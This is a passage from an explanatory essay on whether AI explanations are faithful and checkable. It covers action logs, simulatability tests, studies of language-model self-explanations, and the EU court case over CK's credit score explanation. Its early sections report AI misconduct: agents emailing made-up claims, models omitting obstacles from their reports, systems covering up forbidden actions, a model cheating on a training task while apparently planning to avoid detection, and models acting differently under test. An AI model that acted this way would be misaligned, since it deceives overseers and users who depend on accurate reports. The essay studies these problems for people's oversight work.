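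Agents can also send false statements to outsiders. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes four Claude agents that tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors or made-up claims. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

Developers now test for this kind of behaviour before they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on deceptive interactions with users, with one test about coding and another about a broken search tool. Two months later, OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they failed more often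 than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

So a model's conduct can improve while its reports get worse, and a developer has to measure the two separately. The missing file also shows that a checker who looked only for false statements could have rated these models too highly.

OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. This suggests that the models often had the information but didn't report it unless asked. The instructions might also lead models to report obstacles that never existed, since models told to look for hints sometimes seemed to report hints that weren't there. The results may not carry over fully to ordinary use, because a model that recognises a test may report more carefully during it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs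 of knowing when it was being tested.

The log must also be trustworthy. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other AI systems have sometimes tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. If an agent can edit its own log, a match between the log and the summary is very weak evidence that the summary is true, so the log should be stored where the agent can't change it.

### What an agent did and why it did it

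Suppose a programming agent deletes a test and reports, "I deleted the test because it was out of date." The log confirms the deletion. It may also show that the test had failed a minute earlier, which suggests that the agent deleted it to get rid of the failure. But a test can be both out of date and failing, and the log would be the same whichever reason led the agent to delete it.

The action log doesn't show why an agent deleted a failing test. To find out, someone could restore the test, make it pass, and run the agent again to see whether it still deletes it, or they could look inside the model. When Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, cheated on a training task, the log could show the cheating. A verbaliser, which translates a model's internal activity into text, produced text suggesting that the model was also working out how to avoid detection. Anthropic could not have learned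 this from a list of its actions. But that text is much less reliable than a log, and a plausible motive is the kind of detail a verbaliser might invent.

A bank that used an agent to decide on loans would have the same difficulty. Its log might show that the agent opened the applicant's file, looked up her postcode on the list and refused the loan. A letter recounting those steps would accurately report what the agent did, but the applicant still wouldn't know whether an unlisted postcode would have got her the loan, because the agent might have looked at the list and given it no weight.

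## Tests that join the reader and the system

A refused applicant could find the letter explaining the decision convincing even though it gives a false reason, and user ratings would not reveal the error. A complete record of every multiplication in a neural network would be perfectly faithful, but tests on the model would not show that it was no use to her.

A simulation test can catch both explanations that are false and explanations that are impossible to follow. A reader sees the explanation of one decision, then predicts what the system will do with other inputs. The reader's score is how often the predictions match the system's outputs, and it will usually be low if the explanation has either fault.

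### Scoring a reader's predictions

Researchers call the property that this test measures simulatability. The simplest measure is

simulatability = (new inputs on which the prediction matches the system's output) ÷ (all new inputs tested)

The refused loan applicant earned 40,000, had missed one payment and lived in a listed postcode. She scored 1 and needed 5. Suppose one reader gets the explanation "You missed a payment" and another gets "Your postcode". Each assumes that the stated reason decided the case and predicts the decisions for three applicants with the same income.

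| Altered applicant | Score and decision | Prediction from "You missed a payment" | Prediction from "Your postcode" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments, listed postcode | 8 − 4 = 4, refusal | approval (wrong) | refusal (right) |
| One missed payment, unlisted postcode | 8 − 3 = 5, approval | refusal (wrong) | approval (right) |
| No missed payments, unlisted postcode | 8, approval | approval (right) | approval (right) |

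The postcode explanation scores 3 out of 3, and the missed-payment explanation scores 1 out of 3. A reader who thinks the missed payment was the reason for the refusal gets the two most informative cases wrong.

The postcode explanation's perfect score depends on which applicants are in the test. A fourth applicant might have an unlisted postcode and one missed payment but earn only 30,000. That person scores 6 − 3 = 3 and gets a refusal, while the reader of "Your postcode" expects an approval. The explanation is as true as before, but it doesn't mention income, so its score falls to 3 out of 4.

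### A baseline and no giveaways

A reader may predict well without any explanation. Someone who knows only the original application and the refusal might guess that fixing one problem won't be enough but fixing both will. That guess is right for two of the three applicants in the table, so "You missed a payment" was worse than no explanation.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this comparison into a measure:

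normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A score of 1 means the explanation removed every error, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative score means it misled the reader. For the three applicants, the postcode explanation scores (1 − 2/3) ÷ (1/3) = 1, and the missed-payment explanation scores (1/3 − 2/3) ÷ (1/3) = −1.

The test also has to use inputs whose output the explanation doesn't reveal. If a letter ends "so we refused you" and the reader has to predict the decision on that same application, even the false letter about an unstable job will get a perfect score. A letter that adds "with an unlisted postcode you would have passed" also reveals the decision on the second applicant in the table, so asking about that applicant tests little more than reading comprehension.

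### Early tests with students

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, combined these controls in experiments with 32 undergraduates who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two kinds of neural network, one that labelled film reviews as positive or negative and one that used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000.

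In the "forward" test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new cases. They studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated their predictions on the new cases. In the "counterfactual" test, they saw an input, the model's output and an altered version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the altered version, first without an explanation and then with one.

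Hase and Bansal also made sure that the models were wrong as often as they were right, so students could not succeed just by giving the correct answer. Half of the alterations changed the model's output, so repeating the original output would not work either.

The study compared five kinds of explanation, including LIME and a "prototype" method that shows a known example the model treats as similar. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by about 11 percentage points, and prototypes raised it by about 10 in the counterfactual tests. No other result was clearly different from zero. About one of the paper's 20 comparisons would pass its significance test by chance, so even these two gains are tentative. The sample was also too small to rule out useful gains from the other methods.

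In one case, a model rated a review describing a "bittersweet film" as positive, and an explanation method called Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient reason. An altered version of the review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the model rated it negative. The explanation didn't help predict this new rating because it covered only reviews containing "bittersweet".

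### Explanations people like and explanations that predict

The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict who would get the altered cases right. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A weak connection is possible, but nobody could use such ratings to identify the explanations that work.

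Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, found the same for explanations written by language models. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say yes when asked whether penguins can fly. The researchers had language models write follow-up questions like this one, asked people what answer the explanation implied for each, and compared those answers with the model's actual ones. They left out questions for which the explanation implied no answer.

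In one case, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries seldom eat pork. This explanation would lead a reader to expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find. The explanation was sensible, but it gave the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would answer.

Predictions drawn from the explanations matched the models' answers about 80% of the time on these yes-or-no questions. That figure is hard to interpret because the study did not measure how often predictions made without explanations would match. The measure can detect bad explanations, though. When the researchers made models argue for the answer they had rejected, the match rate fell from 83% to 38%.

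Other people rated the same explanations for plausibility. Different raters' scores correlated at nearly 0.4, so they agreed to some extent on which explanations were good. But plausibility had almost no correlation with correct prediction of the models' answers (0.01 to 0.02). Chen and colleagues conclude that training on human approval may not make explanations more predictive.

### What self-explanations add

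The most thorough recent test had more favourable results. Mayne and colleagues gave 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, short descriptions of people or situations and asked for a decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. The two cases in each pair differed in at most two features. Taking both cases from the data avoided medically impossible patients.

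Five other language models predicted the decision on the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. Every model's explanations raised accuracy, by 4 to 11 percentage points, which is 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

The average does not show that some explanations were very misleading. For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such pair, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. Explanations of such moral dilemmas were the least useful, with a normalised gain of 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes.

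### Right predictions from the wrong mechanism

An explanation can help with prediction without describing how the system works. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped prediction more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide.

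But explanations from other models still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. With GPT-5 models, for example, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models. The other models had no access to the process they were explaining, so they could only give reasons that would make sense of the answer. These reasons helped because different models tend to decide such cases in similar ways. Most of the gain is therefore not evidence that an explanation came from the process behind the decision.

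Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59 is an extreme case. A reader who believed that the model carried the 1 would correctly predict its answer to every sum it gets right, so the account would get a perfect score on those sums even though the model used another method. To show that the account is wrong, a tester would need sums on which the two methods lead to different answers, such as ones where the model makes a mistake.

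Inputs that usually occur together cause the same problem. For example, to separate the effect of a listed postcode from that of a poor district, a tester might have to invent an applicant less realistic than any in the bank's files.

### When people take the test

All five predictors in that study were language models, which may get more out of an explanation than people do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested both people and language models. They gave 28 people GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, with and without its explanations, and asked them to predict the model's answers to related questions.

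People's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with the explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant changed a right prediction to a wrong one because the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, a detail that didn't determine the model's next answer.

The language models that took the test improved far more. Averaged over explanations from three models, the weaker judge gained about 30 percentage points and the stronger one about 15. On the questions that people also answered, the model judge made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, while random guessing would give 50% agreement.

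Chen and colleagues had found GPT-4 to be a much better substitute for people, agreeing with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other. But Chen's participants had to decide what an explanation logically implied and could answer that it implied nothing, while Hong and Roth's had to guess what GPT-4 would do. A model may be a good substitute for careful readers applying a rule but a poor one for ordinary readers making a guess, so a bank that wants to know whether its customers understand its letters should test the letters on customers.

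### Training models to be predictable

Developers can also use the simulation test as a reward. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) ran a model on a question with and without a hint. A second model read the reasoning from the run with the hint and tried to predict the answer from the run without it. Reasoning that led to a correct prediction became a good training example. If the prediction was wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning until the prediction was correct.

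To keep the model from simply blaming every hint, Hase and Potts also penalise reasoning that claims an influence the hint didn't have. They score the result as

G-mean = √(share of real influences detected × share of non-influences correctly left alone)

A model that flagged every hint as an influence would get a G-mean of √(1 × 0) = 0. On one set of logic questions, training raised the share of real influences that the second model detected from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. On a general knowledge test, G-mean rose by about 35 points.

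Training could improve the model's explanations without improving its decisions. In one example, a user described eating the doughnut her husband had been saving, and added that she didn't think it was a big deal. Before training, the model noted her opinion in its reasoning but presented its agreement as its own moral judgement. After training, it still agreed with her, but a reader could see why, because it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable and that it would adjust its answer to match her view.

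The gains were much smaller on questions without planted hints. Accuracy at predicting answers to related questions rose by about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets this happened because the answers had become easier to predict, not because the reasoning had become more informative. Training on hints did not carry over to these questions, and it helped little with hints against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect, where G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%. Someone who trained a lending model this way would have to cover many kinds of influence, and could not assume that the model's explanations would mention the others.

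Pres, Li and colleagues argue in *Position* (August 2026) that developers should train models for such consistency in general. Most training scores each answer separately. They propose also scoring groups of related answers, giving 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they conflict. A lending model would lose a point if, according to its explanation, an unlisted postcode would have changed its decision, but it still refused the same applicant with an unlisted postcode.

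Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy such a rule by giving answers too cautious to be useful. For example, "We considered your whole application" fits any decision. They propose rewarding helpful and specific answers as well as consistency.

A model can also become consistent by changing its behaviour to fit its description. Pres and colleagues count this as a benefit, since a model could learn to act according to the values it states. It could be a problem for a lender, however. If a model's refusal letters falsely gave missed payments as the reason, the model might learn to refuse everyone who had missed one. This would make the letters true by changing who gets a loan.

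### Which written steps change the answer

A chain of thought can run to hundreds of steps, and a reader may want to know which of them mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (September 2026) tests whether readers can tell from the text. It compares the steps they judge important with the steps that affect the answer. The readers were four Qwen language models, not people.

To measure a step's actual importance, the researchers cut off the reasoning just before the step and just after it, and had the original model finish it 50 times from each point. They then calculated

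importance = (share of reruns reaching the original answer after the step) − (share before it)

In one geometry problem, a model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The two remarks look almost equally important on the page, but the first made no difference. The second led the model to a wrong sign in a coordinate and raised the chance of its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

The main comparison used math solutions written by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. The researchers called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps qualified. The judges saw the question, the correct answer and the whole solution, and estimated each step's importance on a scale from −1 to 1.

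The researchers scored how well each judge ranked the consequential steps above the others. Random ranking would score about 0.02. Even a perfect judge could reach only about 0.6, because 50 reruns give an imprecise estimate of each step's importance. The best judge scored 0.065, which is better than chance but far below 0.6.

Training the judges on measured importance helped, mainly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The trained judges scored 0.28 to 0.30 on those solutions, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on solutions that ended in a right answer. Part of this gap may exist because the small model often settled on a wrong answer only in its last step, and a judge can learn to pick the last step without understanding the rest.

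A step can also be necessary to the argument and still have zero importance on this measure. If a model calculating a loan score writes "8 − 3 − 4 = 1", it will probably do the same subtraction in every rerun, so the step doesn't change the chance of the final answer. A reader could still reasonably call the step essential. But the judges were asked specifically for the change in probability, so a different idea of importance doesn't easily explain their low scores.

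The researchers also used the measure to study hints. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 online posts and asked for a verdict on each writer. Most readers had judged these writers to be in the wrong. The model's reasoning contained at least one consequential step in 58% of cases. When the prompt added that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong, the figure fell to 15%. In most of the remaining cases, the answer was probably settled before the reasoning began, and even a step that mentioned the expert had no measurable effect on the answer.

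Nobody has yet shown how well people would do at this task. They might notice things that the Qwen models missed, but Hong and Roth's participants benefited much less from explanations than model judges did, so there is little reason to expect people to do better than the models.

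## A court case: what a refused customer is owed

The refused loan applicant is invented, but much the same thing happened to an Austrian woman called CK in the court papers. A mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with her, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached its result. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, which ruled on 27 February 2025.

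CK relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Dun & Bradstreet had only scored CK, and the phone operator had made the decision to refuse her. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU had ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the business that buys the score bases its own decision largely on it.

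### What the company told her

According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company gave CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting". It argued that it didn't have to tell her more because the rest was a trade secret. Austria's data protection authority and Federal Administrative Court both disagreed. In October 2019, the court found that CK could not tell from the company's answer how it had arrived at her score.

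"Equal weighting" would explain very little even if it were true. If the company used CK's address, for example, she still wouldn't know whether it had raised or lowered her score, or by how much.

The answer also conflicted with the refusal. The information CK received, including the score, showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had turned her down because the assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough for a €10 contract. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), Vienna's administrative court, thought it highly probable that the company's information was false. It is also possible that the operator set an extremely high pass mark, though that would be odd for such a cheap contract, or that the company sent the operator a different score from the one it gave CK. The CJEU does not decide such facts, so it left the matter to the Vienna court.

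Dun & Bradstreet gave CK no further information after the 2019 decision. The city authority responsible for enforcing the decision did not do so, because it concluded that the company had already told her enough. CK challenged this in the Vienna court, which had to specify exactly what information the company must hand over, so it asked the CJEU what the GDPR requires.

### How the Court reached its answer

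The CJEU started with the word "meaningful" and compared the regulation's language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese words mean something like "useful", the Romanian one means "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish ones refer to the information's importance. The English and German words can mean either that the information is easy to understand or that it has some value. The Court decided that these meanings complement each other. Its standard is therefore more demanding than the NIST principle also called "meaningful", which requires only that people can understand the explanation.

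Next, the Court looked at the rest of the regulation, which requires companies to communicate in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, in plain language. Finally, it considered that the information is meant to help people use their GDPR right to contest an automated decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The Court concluded that the regulation gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced in their case.

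The company must therefore explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful to the system. A description of how credit scoring usually works would not be enough, nor would a plausible reason that played no part in the calculation. If the Vienna court finds that the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one described to CK, the company must explain how it reached the real result, and her right to an explanation also covers the difference between the two assessments.

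She must also be able to follow the explanation. The Court ruled that a company can't comply by sending the customer a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step in the process, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company must explain its process even if it is complicated. This is difficult for a lender that uses a large neural network, since it can't simply hand over the network's calculations, which nobody could read, or decline to explain them.

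The Court suggested one way to meet both demands. For a credit profile, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how much the result would have changed if CK's personal data had been different. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and her colleagues proposed in 2017. But this information alone would let the company choose which change to mention. The lender in the loan example could truthfully tell the applicant that it would have approved her with an income of 60,000, without mentioning the postcode list. The judgment makes this harder because it also requires the explanation to help people understand which of their personal data the system used.

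### Trade secrets

Under Austrian law, people generally had no right of access to their data if access would endanger a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that EU law precludes such a rule, because the right of access and the trade secrets have to be weighed against each other case by case, and a country can't fix the outcome in advance.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data now has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. The customer may still see only part of the information, though the GDPR's preamble states that protecting trade secrets and other people's data should not lead to a refusal of all information.

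### Three letters to the loan applicant

The three letters below illustrate how the ruling might apply to the refused applicant in the loan example, who scored 1 and needed 5. No court has considered these letters.

**Probably too opaque:** "S = 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 4x₃ = 1. Minimum: 5. Application refused."

This formula is completely faithful to the system, but the applicant can't tell which facts about her the symbols stand for. It might be acceptable with its terms written in words, since it is very short and the Court objected to complex formulas. A real credit model would usually be much longer.

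**Clear but inaccurate:** "We gave equal weight to your income, your payment record and your address, and the result was below our minimum."

Anyone can understand this letter, which resembles what Dun & Bradstreet told CK. But the system did not weigh the three facts equally. The postcode counted against the applicant more than the missed payment did. From the letter, she might reasonably but wrongly infer that a clean payment record would help her as much as moving house.

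This explanation would probably be acceptable: "We used three facts about you. Your income of 40,000 earned 8 points. You lost 3 points for a missed payment and 4 because your postcode is on a list of areas for which we deduct points. That left you with 1 point, and you needed 5. We would have approved you if your postcode had not been on the list, or if your income had been 60,000. We would still have refused you if you had not missed a payment and everything else had been the same."

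This letter identifies the data, describes the system's calculation, and tells her which changes would have made a difference. If the lender considered the postcode list a trade secret, it would have to show the list to the authority or court, which might allow the lender to tell her only that her postcode is on it.

The letter explains the refusal but doesn't justify it. The customer may now want to know why her area is on the list and whether such a list is legal. A lender could meet its duty to explain and still lose on both points.

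### What happened next

The CJEU interprets EU law but leaves the dispute itself to the national court, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The Vienna court does not appear to have published a decision applying the ruling to CK's case, so it isn't clear whether CK, who first complained before October 2019, ever got her explanation.

On 11 March 2025, within two weeks of the ruling, Austria's data protection authority wrote to the trade association for credit agencies that the ruling sets a high standard (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It said that a general description of how scoring works would probably not be enough, and that the answer must address the individual's own case. It repeated the Court's suggestion about different personal data, and warned that it would apply the ruling immediately and could fine companies that broke the rules.

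The authority has since found at least one company in breach. The privacy organisation noyb (2025) published a redacted decision against a company that automatically calculated a "RiskIndicator" for a person and passed it on. The company had not told the complainant that it was making automated decisions or given meaningful and understandable information about the logic involved. The authority also found that the scoring itself violated the complainant's right not to be subject to a fully automated decision.

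Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) has since made the right harder to use. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and he later asked the credit agency to explain the logic behind it. A lower court ruled in his favour because sellers use such scores to decide whether customers may pay by instalments or invoice, so the score could have affected him. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling on 11 June 2026 because the lower court had established only that possibility, not that anyone had actually made a decision about him based on the score.

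CK would pass this test if the score led to her refusal, but other people may struggle to prove that a score affected them. A shop that offers only prepayment at the checkout may never tell the customer that a score was the reason. German courts have handled this problem differently. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), from April, held that if a business pays for an agency's scores, a court should presume that the scores largely determined its decision, unless someone shows otherwise. OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), an appeal court ruling from July, put more of the burden on the person who complains. It refused a claim against automated scoring where the claimant had not set out a decision based largely on the score. The Bayreuth approach seems fairer, because the business knows how it used the score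 and the customer usually doesn't.

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation when a decision involves a "high-risk" system, a category that includes credit assessment. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, a person can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. Since the right concerns the system's role in a decision, it could help people whose cases fall outside the GDPR right because an employee also took part.

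Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment to the Act took effect six days earlier. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that the amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk systems used in credit assessment, employment and several other areas until 2 December 2027.

It isn't clear whether the delay covers Article 86. According to the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the new dates concern the requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it keeps its original date and the right already applies. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Chapter III, Section 1. A lender could argue that until those rules apply, no system is legally high-risk and Article 86 covers nothing. Until a court or the legislature settles this, a refused customer can rely more safely on the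 GDPR.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law has long required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether or not a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a refused applicant can get a statement of the specific, principal reasons. According to a 2023 circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The word "actually" has the same effect here as in the European judgment, and it would rule out "Your job is unstable" in the loan example.

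The American duty also resembles the European one in making no exception for complex technology. The ABA Banking Journal (2022) reports that an earlier CFPB circular bars lenders from using the excuse that their technology is too complicated or opaque to understand.

But a list of principal reasons has the same weakness as a feature attribution. A notice could accurately list the missed payment and the postcode, and the applicant still wouldn't know which of them was decisive in her case.

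The CFPB has recently cut back its rules and guidance in this area. Steptoe's *CFPB withdraws guidance on immigrant fair lending* reports that in May 2025 the agency withdrew guidance documents, many of which interpreted the Act or Regulation B. Even if the two circulars were among them, lenders would still have to give reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and the regulation.

A 2026 change to Regulation B may matter more to applicants. *CFPB guts core Equal Credit Opportunity Act protections*, from the consumer law organisation NCLC, describes how the new rule removed liability for "disparate impact". Under the old rule, a lending practice with an unjustified discriminatory effect could be illegal even if the lender didn't intend that effect. An applicant who learned that she was refused a loan because of a postcode list could have argued that the list mostly excluded one ethnic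 group. She can still ask for the reason, but Regulation B no longer supports that argument.

### Whether a court could detect a false explanation

The Vienna court had asked the CJEU whether CK must receive enough information to check that the explanation is true. It argued that the right would otherwise be worthless, since any company could give false information. The CJEU's answer on checking covers only her right to verify that the personal data about her are correct. The CJEU requires the explanation to be true but does not say how she could find out whether it is.

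The Vienna court's expert, a university professor, had proposed a method. The company would first disclose:

- the facts about CK that went into the score;
- the formula;
- the number that the company assigned to her for each fact;
- the ranges within which different data get the same number, such as an age band.

CK could then put her own numbers into the formula and see whether it produced her score. But a company could invent a formula that gave the right result for one person. The expert therefore also wanted a list of at least 100 scores that the company had calculated with the same method in the six months before and after CK's. The company would document the calculation for all of them, or for at least 25 that the court selected, and would have to justify every score that didn't match the formula. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to the company's systems.

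This is a serious test, and much better than asking CK whether she found the explanation convincing. How much it could detect depends on the number of cases. Suppose the disclosed formula gives the wrong score for 2% of customers, and the court picks cases at random. The chance that every case matches anyway is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13% with 100 cases, and 0.98²⁵ ≈ 60% with 25.

A false formula could also match every score if it replaced one input with another that usually occurs with it, for example by listing low income in place of a poor district. The expert would see nothing wrong and so have no reason to ask for access to the systems. With that access, the expert could expose the substitution by changing one of the two inputs and rerunning the calculation.

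The expert's plan also conflicts with the need for a short explanation. Someone checking the company's account needs the formula and 100 worked examples, but the CJEU considers that kind of material too much for a customer. The customer could instead get a letter, and the authority or court the technical material. The GDPR already lets data protection authorities demand any information they need for their work. But the judgment obliges companies to hand over protected information only when they claim that the explanation contains trade secrets or other people's data. A company that sends a clear but false letter and claims no secrets may never have to show anyone its system, unless the customer notices a contradiction, as CK did.

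Her case is good evidence of what European law requires and how little one company provided. It does not show that courts can verify the explanation of a complex model, because the expert's method assumes a simple formula that someone can write down and recalculate. To check an explanation of a neural network, the authority would need to run the model on altered applications. The Supreme Administrative Court's 2026 ruling gives no guidance on that, because the court decided the case on whether there had been a decision to explain at all.
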